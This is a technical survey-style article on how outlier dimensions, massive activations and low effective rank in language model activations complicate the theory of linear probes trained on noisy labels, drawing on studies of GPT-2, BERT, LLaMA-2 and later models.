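# Anisotropy, Outlier Dimensions and Massive Activations as a Problem for the Theory of Linear Probes

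## Linear probes, noisy labels and the shape of activation data

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to the internal activations of a trained neural network to predict some property of the network's input. Researchers train only the probe and leave the network unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the role of each intermediate layer. Linguists and computer scientists then applied it to language, testing whether a layer's activations encoded syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Engineers now also build probes as classifiers for deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares linear probes with heavier alternatives for Google's Gemini models.

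A probe's training labels usually include some errors, and statisticians have proved many theorems about what a linear classifier learns from such labels. Most of these theorems assume that the data's variance is spread fairly evenly over many directions. Language model activations are often quite different. They can have a large mean vector shared by all inputs, a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest, rare values thousands of times the typical size, and most of their variance in a few directions.

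How much this matters depends on which of three questions we ask. The first is whether real activations meet the conditions of a theorem. The second is whether the theorem's conclusion holds even if they don't, which is possible because such conditions are usually sufficient but not necessary. The third is whether the model uses the probe's direction, since a probe can predict a label from information that plays no part in the model's output. On this third question, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that information can be present in a network without justifying the conclusions people draw from its presence.

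### Activations, examples and wrong labels

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write this step as h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)), where F_ℓ is the attention and feed-forward computations of layer ℓ. The vector h is called the residual stream, and its entries are the activations discussed here. The number of entries, p, is fixed for each model (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B).

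To make a training set, a researcher runs n texts through the model, takes one activation vector x from a chosen layer for each text, and pairs it with a label y. The vector usually comes from the last token, because the model has processed the whole text only at that point. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. A mean-pooled probe, one of the baselines in the Gemini work, instead averages its output over all tokens of the text. The choice between the last token and all tokens determines which tokens' peculiarities enter the data.

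The label noise rate η is the share of training labels that have been flipped. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random, at eleven rates from 0 to 0.5, and tested the probes on correct labels. Their motivating case is data collected from users, some of whom answer at random. Such a user gets a yes-or-no question wrong half the time, so η = 0.1 corresponds to one careless user in five. Unless stated otherwise, η refers from here on to random flips, which are independent of the activation. These are easier for a probe to handle than systematic errors. When annotators mislabel a particular kind of text, their errors are predictable from the activations, and a probe can learn those errors as if they were the concept.

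### Four ways to fit a probe

The labels are +1 and −1, and the probe predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is its weight vector and b is an optional intercept. Four fitting methods recur in the literature.

Least squares chooses w to minimise the sum of (w·x_i − y_i)² over the training examples. Logistic regression minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)), which penalises confident mistakes heavily and rewards confident correct answers slightly. In practice most people add a ridge penalty λ‖w‖², proportional to the squared length of w. In a typical example, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits a penalised logistic probe to last-token activations and tunes the size of the penalty on separate data.

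The max-margin classifier is the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points. Its weight vector w minimises ‖w‖² subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i. The classifier exists only if some hyperplane separates the two labels perfectly.

A mean-difference probe needs no optimisation, because its direction is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used such probes at each of a model's 80 layers, taking the difference between activations from testing and deployment contexts. Random label flips do little systematic harm to these probes. If the classes are balanced, flipping a share η of the labels at random multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2η without changing its direction, so at η = 0.1 it is a fifth shorter.

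### Two regimes

Whether a probe can reproduce its wrong labels depends first on the number of training examples, n, and the dimension of the activations, p. If n is at most p and the activation vectors are linearly independent, the equations w·x_i = y_i have a solution for any labels, even random ones. If n is well above p, there is generally no exact solution, and the correct labels mostly outweigh the wrong ones in the fit. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence on 23,717 sentences, more than five times the width of LLaMA-2-7B's residual stream. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 examples, which put n below p. The threshold is not exact, because separating the labels requires only that each w·x_i have the right sign, which can remain possible for some n above p.

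A probe may not reach a perfect fit even when one exists. A ridge penalty or early stopping can keep w from growing large enough to fit the examples with flipped labels.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that when a classification problem has more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, but only some of them do well on new data. Performance on new data therefore depends on which of these directions the training algorithm finds. The algorithm's tendency to find some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

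For least squares, gradient descent from w = 0 converges to the shortest w that fits the data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) writes this w as Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the examples. For logistic regression on separable data, the loss has no minimum, because doubling a w that already classifies every example correctly always lowers the loss. Since w grows without bound, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it is worth studying the direction in which w grows.

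Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction is the max-margin one for every linearly separable dataset, starting point and sufficiently small step size. Roughly, once w is long, an example with score y_i w·x_i contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−y_i w·x_i). This contribution shrinks exponentially as the score grows, so the examples nearest the boundary supply nearly all of each further step. In the limit, w is a non-negative combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that characterises the max-margin solution.

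The result lets theorists study the max-margin classifier in place of a trained logistic probe, but convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the error in direction is of order 1/log t for almost every dataset, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the error in direction means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A real probe stopped at a sensible time may still be some distance from the max-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues also recall an older result that a ridge-penalised logistic fit tends to the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. With a penalty of ordinary size, the two directions generally differ.

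### What a change of scale does

Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by 20 leaves the information in the data unchanged, but with some fitting methods it changes the probe's predictions.

An unpenalised least-squares probe with more examples than dimensions respects it. Replace each x by Ax, where A is any invertible matrix. The weight vector A⁻ᵀw then gives on the new data exactly the output that w gave on the old, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·x. So the same prediction rules are available as before. Squared error depends only on the outputs, and if X has full rank p the minimiser is unique, so it must be the same rule. The weight on the enlarged coordinate shrinks twentyfold and every prediction stays put, on test data as well. (The weight vector, read as an arrow in activation space, does change until one converts it back, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret the arrow.)

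The argument fails when the length of w helps to select the solution. In a small example from Soudry and colleagues, two positive points lie at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and two negative points are their mirror images through the origin. The max-margin direction is (1, 1). Multiplying the second coordinate by 20 moves the positive points to (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10). Only (1.5, 10) and its mirror image still lie on the margin, so the solution becomes proportional to (1.5, 10). In the original units that is (1.5, 200), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. The new classifier labels a point at (1, −0.2) negative, although the first labels it positive.

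A large coordinate needs only a small weight to produce a given output, so any rule that favors short weight vectors also favors large coordinates. Minimum-norm least squares and ridge regression both do this. The mean-difference probe depends on scale even more directly, because multiplying a coordinate by 20 also multiplies its weight by 20, so its contribution to the output grows by a factor of 400.

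The optimiser matters too. Soudry and colleagues ran a larger version of their example with the same factor of 20. Gradient descent moved towards the max-margin direction of the rescaled data, but Adam, which adapts its step size for each coordinate, had not converged to it after two million passes. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to steepest descent under other measures of length. Rescaling coordinates changes that measure, so the shift in the limit is expected.

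### The mixture model and four departures from it

Theorems about flipped labels need a model of the data. The standard one, in the notation of Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, is

x = yμ + z.

The true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is half the difference between the two class means, and z is a random deviation with mean zero and covariance Σ, independent of y. In the Gaussian mixture model, z is Gaussian. The probe is given x and a label that equals −y with probability η and y otherwise. No classifier can predict these noisy labels with accuracy above 1 − η on average. Overfitting is benign when a probe fits all its training labels and still comes close to that accuracy on new ones. According to Hashimoto and colleagues' review of earlier theorems, those that allowed flipped labels covered only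 a nearly isotropic Σ, meaning one with almost equal variance in every direction.

Real activations can differ from this picture in four ways, which papers sometimes conflate under the word "anisotropy". Suppose activations have only two coordinates, z has variance 1 in each, and μ has length about 1.

A *shared mean* is an average activation common to examples of every class. If we add (50, 50) to every point, the cloud keeps its shape and Σ is still the identity, but the class means are no longer symmetric about the origin, and any two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.999. Many authors use "anisotropy" to mean this high average cosine, although the variance here is isotropic. An unpenalised intercept b can absorb a shared mean, but Soudry and colleagues note that the common trick of appending a constant 1 to each vector adds b² to the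 quantity that the max-margin problem minimises, so the intercept is then penalised.

An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate whose mean size or variance far exceeds that of the others across most tokens. If we remove the shift and raise the first coordinate's variance from 1 to 1,000, that coordinate's typical size becomes about 32 at every token. Vectors then lie nearly parallel or nearly opposite to each other. Both signs are equally common, so the average cosine is about zero and does not detect this anisotropy.

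A *massive activation* is an extreme value that appears in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens. If the first coordinate has variance 1 again, but is set to 1,000 at one token in every thousand, its variance over all tokens is about 1,000. The covariance matrix is then the same as in the previous case to within rounding, but the data are very different, because 999 tokens in every thousand are ordinary. Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions in real models. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, none of the coordinates with massive activations was among the outlier dimensions (10 and 25, respectively) that they identified by an earlier criterion. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the two.

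A probe that reads only last tokens may never receive a massive activation that occurs only at the first token. In LLaMA-2-7B, however, the first full stop or line break also carries massive activations, and in a one-sentence text the first full stop is usually the last token. The extreme value then appears in every training example at nearly the same size, which gives the probe's inputs a large shared mean.

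*Low effective rank* means that a few directions carry most of the variance, whether or not those directions line up with coordinates. Rotating the outlier-dimension cloud by 45 degrees gives each coordinate a variance of 500.5 and the two a correlation of 0.998. Neither coordinate stands out, but the variance is as concentrated as before. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would remove this concentration in the unrotated cloud but not in the rotated one. An outlier dimension also doesn't always produce low effective rank in a space of realistic size, though how far the rank is from low depends on the formula used to calculate it.

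### Measuring effective rank

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances along its principal directions. The trace tr(Σ) is their sum, ‖Σ‖ is the largest, and ‖Σ‖_F² is the sum of their squares. Ordinary rank counts every direction with non-zero variance, however small, which for noisy data is nearly all of them. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) therefore also reports measures of how broadly the variance is spread. Four such measures are in common use.

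The running example has p = 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA-2-7B, n = 200 training examples and η = 0.1, so about 20 of the labels are wrong. The covariance Σ is diagonal, with 4,095 coordinates of variance 1 and one of variance 36,855, which accounts for exactly 90% of the total variance of 40,950. This dominant coordinate has a typical size of about 192, while the others together form a vector of length about 64. The example does not fix the class difference μ, because the effect of the dominant coordinate depends on how much of μ lies along it.

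| Measure | Formula | All variances equal | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effective rank | tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ | 4,096 | 1.11 |
| Second effective rank, or participation ratio | tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² | 4,096 | 1.23 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ), with qⱼ = λⱼ/tr(Σ) | 4,096 | 3.18 |
| Principal components for 90% of variance | smallest k with λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.9 tr(Σ) | 3,687 | 1 |

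The second effective rank is 40,950² / (36,855² + 4,095), or about 1.2. When one direction holds a share s of the variance and the rest is spread thinly over many others, the first measure is roughly 1/s and the second roughly 1/s². Bartlett and colleagues prove that the first never exceeds the second, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the second never exceeds the entropy-based one.

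An "effective rank" reported without its definition is therefore hard to interpret. With a milder outlier, one coordinate of variance 100 among 4,095 of variance 1, the first effective rank is 42 and the second is about 1,250. The count of components is sensitive to its threshold. In the running example, one component is enough to explain 90% of the variance, but 95% takes 2,049. The entropy formula can be applied either to the singular values of a matrix or to their squares, as *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) points out. For a centred activation matrix, the squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of the covariance. In the limit of many samples, the running example gives 3.18 with the squared values and about 3,400 with the unsquared ones. Some authors also divide by the number of eigenvalues. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta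 and colleagues, 2026) does so for both the entropy-based measure and the participation ratio of hidden states, which would be 0.0008 and 0.0003 for the running example.

Bartlett and colleagues define the first two measures more generally, for the eigenvalues left after dropping the k largest. With k = 1, the running example loses its dominant coordinate, and both measures rise from just above 1 to 4,095.

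## Outlier dimensions in GPT-2, RoBERTa and later models, and what removing them does

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the vectors for any two words in GPT-2's final layer point in almost the same direction, and called this "anisotropy". In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel traced most of this anisotropy to a few outlier coordinates, which they called "rogue dimensions".

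### A few coordinates behind most of the similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel studied GPT-2 and XLNet, which predict text token by token, and BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in masked words. All four models date from 2018 or 2019, and each has 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Coordinate i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖) to the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v. They averaged this contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, then divided it by the average cosine to get the coordinate's share. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be about 0.13%.

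| Final layer of | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

One layer earlier in XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity, which was 0.98. With the top five coordinates removed, the average stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model.

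A coordinate with a large but constant value would push every cosine towards 1 without changing which pairs of tokens are more alike than others. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel recalculated the cosines without the top coordinates. The r² columns show how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained, which was 3% in XLNet's final layer. The top coordinate there had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. It also varied enough that it almost alone determined which tokens looked similar. This matters for probes because a probe's intercept can absorb a constant but not variance.

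The coordinates with the highest variance responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first-position tokens from different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. Some of the variance in some rogue dimensions may therefore come from massive activations, which researchers had not yet distinguished from rogue dimensions in 2021.

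The researchers also tested whether the models relied on these coordinates. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

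Finally, they standardised the vectors, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and compared the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising improved the agreement in nearly every layer, but not in BERT's early layers. The late layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, then matched human ratings at least as well as the middle layers. Subtracting the mean alone made little difference in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their outlier dimensions still had high variance.

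This is good evidence that outlier dimensions can obscure information when a measure weights all coordinates equally. It is weaker evidence about probes, since a fitted probe can put a small weight on an unhelpful coordinate. Later work has mostly supported the geometric findings but disputed the suggestion that these coordinates matter little to the model.

### Why the outliers line up with single coordinates

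It isn't obvious why an outlier should lie on a single coordinate. A transformer's layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with the same outputs but different activations. A large feature should then lie in some arbitrary direction, spread over many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic looked for the reason using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates.

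Their test measures the kurtosis of the entries in each token's activation vector. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features lie in random directions, the entries look like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3. A higher value means a few entries are far larger than the rest. The model's activations had a kurtosis well above 3, but after one fixed random rotation it fell to almost exactly 3.

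In the running example, when the dominant coordinate has its typical size of 192, the vector's 4,096 entries have a kurtosis of about 3,300. A random rotation reduces this to about 3 but, as with the two-coordinate cloud, leaves the variance as concentrated as before. Ridge, max-margin, minimum-norm and mean-difference probes would make the same predictions on the rotated data, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. Alignment with coordinates matters mainly for remedies that treat coordinates separately, such as standardising or deleting them.

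Elhage and colleagues then tested two explanations. One was LayerNorm, which normalises a token's vector before or after each computation. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats coordinates as special. They trained a model with a version that omits the subtraction and uses a single scale for all coordinates. The model's activations had tails at least as heavy as with standard LayerNorm.

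The other explanation was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping them in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss. Models trained with a random rotation at every read from and write to the residual stream also performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly disappeared. The alignment thus seems to develop when many layers work in the same coordinates.

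That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, which makes the existing coordinates special during training. Elhage and colleagues did not test this directly and called their conclusion provisional.

### What a model loses without them

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that two coordinates could be essential to BERT. They flagged coordinates whose learned LayerNorm scale and offset were both at least three standard deviations from their average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, these were coordinates 308 and 381.

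Setting the scales and offsets of BERT's two outlier coordinates to zero in all 12 layers raised its loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to RoBERTa's outliers raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling equally many random coordinates had almost no effect on either model. The damage extended to other tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT further on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and then disabled both coordinates, which lowered accuracy by 27.9 points from 84.1%. When they disabled the coordinates before this training, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, because the rest of the network could learn to do without them.

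These results conflict less with Timkey and van Schijndel's than they seem to. Kovaleva and colleagues chose a coordinate by its learned weights and zeroed it in every layer, so later layers could not restore it and errors could build up. Timkey and van Schijndel chose a coordinate by its contribution to cosine similarity and zeroed it in one late layer. They acknowledged that zeroing a rogue dimension often changes predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but argued that a coordinate's influence on the model is out of proportion to its influence on cosine similarity.

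Larger models depend on their outliers even more heavily. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 extreme values per input sequence, all in six coordinates. Zeroing these coordinates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

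Dettmers and colleagues wanted to store activations and weights in 8-bit numbers. The model could not do without its few outlier coordinates, but they made 8-bit storage less accurate. When all coordinates share a scale, the largest value sets it, leaving few distinct levels for the smaller ones. With a simple 8-bit scheme, the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 19.08. Handling the outlier coordinates separately in 16 bits brought it back to 12.45.

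Zeroing a coordinate, however, does more than delete the information in it. If the coordinate has a large mean, zeroing also removes a constant that later layers rely on, and it can change every other coordinate through normalisation. In the running example, an activation vector has a length of about 202, or about 64 without its dominant coordinate. If a later layer divides by the vector's length, zeroing that coordinate makes all the others roughly three times their usual size. A large drop in performance therefore shows that the model depends on the coordinate, but it may depend only on the constant or the effect on scale.

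### Common words

Studies of what outlier dimensions do have repeatedly linked them to word frequency. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of BERT's outlier values correlates with how often the input token occurs in the training data. This correlation does not explain in any simple way the damage caused by disabling an outlier coordinate. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm, but for coordinate 308 it was strong in the early layers, while disabling the coordinate hurt masked-word prediction most in the late ones.

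To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. The model trained on ordinary text developed an outlier whose removal cut MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. For the second model, they replaced many common tokens in the training text with random rare ones, and removing either of its outliers lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. That supports the frequency account, although this model was also less accurate before any removal, at 76.8%, which the researchers note could explain part of the difference. The third model's result is harder to reconcile with the frequency account. Its training text contained about a tenth as many separator tokens, which are among the most frequent tokens, yet removing its one damaging outlier cut accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.

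Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of a function that outlier dimensions serve, in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They counted a value as extreme if its magnitude was in the top 1% across all coordinates and passages, and a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value was extreme. This definition excludes massive activations. They then zeroed the outlier dimensions and had each model predict the next token.

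| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
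| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing an equal number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models of the table, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. Keeping only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B limited its predictions to 195 distinct tokens, most often "the".

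In the single step after the last layer, a model scores each possible next token t by the sum of c_i u_(t,i) over all coordinates, where c is the activation vector and u_t is a fixed vector for that token. The outlier dimensions' contribution to this sum can be separated exactly from that of the other coordinates. When Pythia-12B predicted "the", its 36 outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. They added about the same amount to the score of "the" when the model predicted "States". In those contexts, the other coordinates raised the score of "States" enough to outweigh this boost to "the".

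Macocco and colleagues liken the outlier dimensions to a constant term. A model needs such a term because common words are usually a good guess, but a constant doesn't help a probe distinguish between classes. The nuisance and function readings are compatible here, since the coordinate is useful to the model and the probe's intercept can absorb most of it. But the coordinate isn't perfectly constant. The values of some outlier dimensions correlated with the frequency of the predicted token, so a probe for anything related to that frequency could use them.

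The account does not cover every model. Zeroing the outliers hardly affected OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, and it made Stable-12B's predictions less varied. The results also conflict with those of Puccetti and colleagues, who found that removing BERT's outliers made it predict more frequent words. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict.

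### Subject matter and task labels

A coordinate that changes with the topic of a text is more directly useful to a probe. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) searched for such coordinates with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They zeroed one coordinate at a time in two models, at every layer after the input embedding, and measured accuracy on 50 questions per subject. Zeroing the coordinate whose removal lowered accuracy most for each subject reduced average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B.

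With 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, and picking the coordinate with the largest drop out of thousands exaggerates small effects. Chance cannot explain a fall of 51 points. But Qwen's score after zeroing is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that zeroing the coordinate broke the model in general rather than erasing its knowledge of a subject.

The better evidence for specialised coordinates comes from activations. Roh and colleagues compared high school mathematics and biology questions and found coordinates that took extreme values much more often in one subject than in the other. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 1046 responded most to numbers and symbols in the mathematics questions, and coordinate 2106 to terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in the biology questions. Deleting both coordinates would remove information that a probe could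 use to distinguish the two subjects.

In one biology question, coordinate 334 reached 2,048 at the marker that opens the input and 324 at the first word, then about 130 to 150 at words such as "biology" and "Krebs". The value at the marker looks like a massive activation, but the later values vary with the content. Roh and colleagues call all of these "massive activations", although a probe trained on last tokens would never receive the 2,048.

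The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a difference vector to its activations. This vector was the difference between the average activations for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. Changing only the large coordinates they had selected raised accuracy by 3.1% on average, compared with 1.5% for changing all coordinates. Both figures come from the best settings for each method, so they probably overstate the gains, but they still suggest that the selected coordinates affect the answers.

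An outlier dimension can hold nearly all the information needed for a task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks. They defined an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance, and built a classifier that used only the highest-variance dimension in each model. Using 500 training examples, they computed that dimension's mean and searched for the best classification threshold within 50 units on either side of it.

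In GPT-2, this rule classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the full model. On average over the five tasks, GPT-2 lost 2.9% of its performance, but BERT lost 16.3% and RoBERTa 19.2%, so the result doesn't hold for every model. The coordinate with the highest variance also wasn't always the best one. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, using BERT's highest-variance coordinate lost more than a fifth of the full model's performance, while using the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance lost only 0.6%.

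Rudman and colleagues show that an outlier dimension can carry a label almost by itself, but they trained their models on that label, so the result may not hold for probes on frozen models. Training on a task changes the activations, and it may have moved the label into a dimension that already had high variance. In GPT-2, training further increased the variance of the existing outliers. Their test also measures how well a threshold on the outlier dimension predicts the label, which does not establish that the model's own classifier depends on that dimension.

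### Deleting a coordinate from the probe's input

Most of the experiments above remove a coordinate during the model's forward pass, the computation that turns an input into a prediction. This changes the activations that later layers receive, and researchers measure the effect on the model's behaviour. A researcher can instead run the model normally, record its activations, and delete the coordinate from the recorded vectors before fitting a probe. The researcher then compares this probe with one fitted to the full vectors.

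Deleting a coordinate can easily affect a model and a probe differently. The model may need a coordinate as a constant that is useless to the probe, or a coordinate that the model doesn't use may predict the label very well. The researcher also fits the probe after the deletion, so it can use other information in the remaining coordinates, while the damaged model is not retrained. In the closest parallel, Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT after removing its outliers, and performance fell only slightly.

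A small example shows when deletion from the probe's input helps. Let x₁ be an ordinary coordinate and x₂ an outlier whose standard deviation within each class is 192, as in the running example. The classes are balanced, the labels are correct, and all noise is Gaussian. Consider three ways in which the coordinates might relate to the label y:

- *Pure noise.* x₁ = y + e, where e has standard deviation 1, and x₂ is unrelated to both y and e.
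- *Label.* x₁ is as before, and x₂ = 384y plus independent noise.
- *Shared noise.* x₁ = y + s + e and x₂ = 96s, where s has standard deviation 2 and e has standard deviation 0.5.

| Case | x₂ alone | Best linear rule on both | Mean-difference probe on both, n = 200 | x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 50% | 84.1% | about 50% | 84.1% |
| Label | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Shared noise | 50% | 97.7% | about 50% | 68.6% |

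When x₂ is pure noise, its true class means are equal, but the means of 100 examples per class typically differ by about 27. The useful difference along x₁ is only 2. A mean-difference probe therefore gives x₂ a weight of about 27 and multiplies it by values of around 192, so x₂ almost entirely determines the probe's output. Deleting x₂ raises the probe's accuracy from about 50% to 84%. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random would make the problem slightly worse, since it would shrink the useful difference to 1.6 and leave the spurious one about as large. An unpenalised least-squares probe gains almost nothing from deleting x₂, because with 200 examples and two coordinates it already gives x₂ a tiny weight.

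When x₂ carries the label, deleting it lowers the accuracy of the best rule from 98.7% to 84.1%. Deleting coordinates like those that Rudman and colleagues found in GPT-2 could lower accuracy in the same way.

The shared-noise case is easier to overlook because x₂ has the same mean in both classes, and no threshold on it does better than chance. But x₂ contains exactly the noise that obscures x₁, so the rule x₁ − x₂/96 removes that noise and leaves y + e. Without x₂, the best possible accuracy drops from 97.7% to 68.6%. A mean-difference probe can't find this rule because it ignores correlations between coordinates and, apart from sampling error, gives x₂ no weight. Least squares accounts for those correlations and can find it. A test of single coordinates, like the one Rudman and colleagues used, would wrongly mark x₂ as safe to delete. Checking this requires refitting the probe without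 x₂ and comparing the two probes on correctly labelled examples not used to fit either.

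## Massive activations and effective rank, from LLaMA-2-7B to later models

Unlike outlier dimensions, massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so whether a probe's training data contain any depends on which tokens the researcher keeps. This choice also has a large effect on the measured effective rank.

### Extreme values that act as constants

Sun and colleagues located massive activations by running models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. Within a model, the extreme values appeared in the same few coordinates whatever the text, but the tokens at which they appeared differed between models. The sizes below come from one hidden state per model.

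| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

GPT-2 and MPT follow the pattern of LLaMA-2-13B, while Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral. LLaMA-2-7B produces four massive activations when a text contains a full stop or line break, and two when it doesn't.

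In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last layers. A probe on the final layer therefore mostly avoids them, but its input may still contain the last-layer outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues studied.

Massive activations occur at too few tokens to make a coordinate an outlier dimension by the criterion that Sun and colleagues took from Dettmers and colleagues. The criterion requires large values at 6% or more of the positions in a sequence, and two tokens in a sequence of 4,096 are 0.05%. A coordinate with massive activations could be an outlier dimension only if it were also large at many ordinary tokens.

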